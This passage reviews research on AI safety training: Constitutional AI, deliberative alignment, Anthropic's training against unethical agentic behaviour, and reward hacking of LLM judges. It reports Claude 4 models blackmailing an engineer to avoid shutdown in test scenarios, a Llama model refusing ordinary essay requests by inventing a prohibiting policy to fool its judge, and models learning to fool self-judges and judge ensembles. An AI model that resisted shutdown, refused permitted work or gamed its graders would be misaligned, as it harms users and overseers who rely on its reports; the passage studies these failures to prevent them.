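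To explain this, Sharma and colleagues simulated a problem with 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Feedback on the student's own answers trained it to favor the better ones, but few of them were as good as the teacher's, so copying the teacher worked better.

This finding matters less to a company training the most capable model, because the company has no stronger model to copy. The supervised stage in Constitutional AI used a model's own rewritten answers as examples, and reinforcement learning still helped a great deal. Sharma and colleagues also cautioned against applying their result to human feedback, because people often find it easier to compare good answers than to write them.

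### Teaching the model the rules

In Constitutional AI, the principles help to produce the training data, but the new model doesn't learn their text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how to teach a reasoning model the rules themselves. OpenAI first trains the model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives the model requests together with the relevant safety rules, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer to each. A reward model that can see the rules filters the results. OpenAI then removes the rules from the requests and trains the model on the examples that passed the filter, so the model has to learn to recall and apply the rules. In the last stage, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, and a reward model that can see the rules scores its answers.

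In one example, a user used a simple letter-substitution code to ask for a payment method that the police could not trace. OpenAI's o1 decoded the request in its private reasoning, recalled the rule against helping people break the law, and refused. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted attempts to get around its rules better than GPT-4o and models from two other companies, and refused fewer harmless requests. But the other models differed from o1 in much more than safety training, so the comparison cannot show how much each of the two stages contributed.

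Experiments on open models have produced mixed results for the supervised stage. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu found in *Beyond SFT* (2025) that supervised training on examples of safe reasoning improved safety inconsistently and made models worse at reasoning, and they argued for reinforcement learning. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), supervised training accounted for almost all of the improvement in safety. The starting model, gpt-oss-20b, gave harmful answers to 8.1 percent of dangerous requests disguised as mathematics. The rate fell to 0.7 percent after supervised training on a constitution and to 0.3 percent after reinforcement learning on the same constitution.

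Those two figures come from a version of the constitution without its section on avoiding harm. The researchers had also removed harm from the criteria of the models that judged the training. They then rewarded the model for answering requests instead of refusing them, and compared it with models whose constitutions included the harm section:

| Harmful answers | No constitution | With the harm section | Without the harm section |
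|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reward for answering | 8.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| After 60 steps of it | 81.9% | 55.0–64.3% | 58.7% |

The harm section made almost no difference. The model had learned the rest of its constitution, including a preference for certain cheeses, so the training had worked. Perhaps the training strengthened a habit of refusing that gpt-oss-20b already had. If so, the harm section might matter more for a model without that habit. The constitution as a whole gave some protection against the later reward, but the models still answered more than half of the dangerous requests.

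The form of the rules may matter too. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) reports that a model given a long list of explicit rules matches requests against the list, so it refuses more harmless requests and remains vulnerable to dangers the list doesn't mention. Models trained to reason about example cases were less harmful and refused fewer harmless requests.

### Rewriting the answer

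*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when Anthropic removed individual steps from a newer version of its training. The training was meant to fix a failure in the Claude 4 models, which sometimes chose unethical ways to reach a goal in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in an average of 22 percent of tests across scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

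The first remedy was to train the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and did not give in. This helped surprisingly little, but training worked much better when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons. In another set of examples, less like the test, a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice. To produce these, Claude drafted and improved the users' requests, answered them under instructions to follow its constitution, and rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view.

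| Extra training | Unethical actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Resisting them and explaining why | 3% |
| Advice to users | about 1% |
| Advice, without improving the requests | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the answers | 19% |

When Kutasov and colleagues removed the final rewriting, the advice examples were almost useless. This is consistent with the earlier finding that large models can do without a written critique, because Bai and colleagues kept the rewriting when they removed the critique. Instructing the model to follow the constitution in its first answer isn't enough either, because the 19 percent version included that instruction. Kutasov and colleagues expect newer models to be able to combine some of these steps, so a separate rewriting step may not remain important.

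Testing only on scenarios similar to the training data could easily have misled the researchers about which data worked. Training on such scenarios reduced unethical actions on the test, but did not reduce misbehavior in a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. The model trained on the advice examples, which were very different from the blackmail tests, also did best in the broader assessment.

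Anthropic also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, which includes stories about dangerous AI. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) similarly attributes unsafe behavior in reasoning models to their base models.

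The documents, the conversation examples and reinforcement learning each brought further improvement, and the gains from the documents and examples lasted through reinforcement learning. However, the reinforcement learning in that test rewarded harmless behavior. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, the reward favored harmful answers, and most of the protection from the earlier stages disappeared. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods do not replace good reinforcement learning, and they do not claim that the methods would prevent a model from learning to reward hack.

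### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge that reasons is harder to fool. They trained smaller judges to reproduce the 0 to 9 scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, which served as the standard of quality. Some judges gave a score directly, and others reasoned first. Each small judge's scores were then used as the reward for training another model to answer a wide range of requests, and gpt-oss-120b scored the same answers as a check.

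Every model trained with a non-reasoning judge hacked the reward. Its score from the small judge approached the maximum while its score from the large judge fell. Training with a bigger judge delayed this but did not prevent it. With reasoning judges, both scores rose, but when the researchers read the answers, they saw that this was not a success.

A Llama model had learned to refuse ordinary requests. When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, it claimed that the platform's policy prohibited writing essays. It then added a marker suggesting that the answer had ended, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a policy that forbade exactly this request. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers and found the same strategy in all of them. They rewrote the large judge's instructions several times to warn against it, without success.

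The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the small Llama model scored 89.6 percent, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2. A second model, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, made up extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements and score the other answer lower.

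Liu and colleagues then changed parts of the judge. In the table, agreement is how closely a judge's scores matched the large model's on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Judge | Agreement | Result of training with it |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Large judge's score falls |
| No reasoning, 14B, with a grading guide for each request | 89.7 | Large judge's score falls |
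| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | Large judge's score rises, through deception |
| Reasoning, 8B, without learning from the large model's reasoning | 86.0 | Large judge's score falls |

The judge with the grading guide agreed slightly more closely with the large model than the best reasoning judge did, but it was much easier to exploit in training. Testing judges on a fixed set of answers therefore can't show which one will resist exploitation during training. Most of the debate experiments share this limitation.

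A judge also had to reason at length. Cutting its reasoning from about 980 tokens to 43 lowered its agreement to 79.9 and led to more severe hacking. Learning from the large judge's reasoning was just as important, but it may have given the small judge some of the same weaknesses. If so, the trained model could fool the large judge by learning to fool the small one. GPT-4.1 was fooled as well, which suggests that many judges share some weaknesses. Reasoning made the small judge match the large one more closely under optimization pressure, but the large judge was not a reliable measure of quality.

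### Judges that answer first

Mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can measure this kind of failure without relying on another judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model answer grade-school problems, judge its own answers, and learn to prefer those it had accepted. Zhou calls this self-play, although the model has no opponent. After two rounds of training, the model approved 94 percent of its answers, up from 72 percent, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent.

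Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. The approval rate is

at + (1 − a)w,

where a is the share of answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and w the share of wrong ones it accepts. Even a judge that accepts everything can overstate accuracy by at most 1 − a, which is 80 percentage points when a is 20 percent. When Zhou let the model reason, 84 percent of its answers were right before training, and the gap afterward was only 8.6 points. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that the model usually gets wrong.

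In a control run, Zhou rewarded the model for matching the known answers instead of for the judge's approval. The approval rate was not inflated, and accuracy rose by 3 points. The problem therefore came from the judge's reward, not the training method.

Adding more judges did not stop wrong answers from being approved, because the judges shared many of the same mistakes. Zhou required judges from three different model families to approve an answer unanimously, and they still accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers after training. When Zhou used their unanimous verdict as the reward, the model learned to fool all three and also got better at fooling a fourth judge that played no part in the reward.

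Changing the order in which the judge worked did help. When told to recalculate the answer and reject it if uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2 percent, even though it could see the proposed answer throughout. A judge working independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. This judge could solve 93 percent of the problems alone, so if it worked independently it should accept at most about 7 percent of wrong answers. The 71.9 percent rate shows that seeing the proposed answer had influenced its calculation.

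In another run, the judge solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer, and its verdict served as the reward. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during training. The method prevented reward hacking, but the model's accuracy in mathematics barely changed.

This protection depends on a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, Zhou used best-of-16 selection in place of training and measured how far the judge's approval exceeded the share of programs that worked. Answering first reduced this gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Scalable oversight is meant for cases like the second. Zhou did not test a critic, which might point such a judge to an error that it could check without solving the whole problem. The method also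 needs answers that a program can check automatically by matching, such as a number, and a transit report has no such answer.
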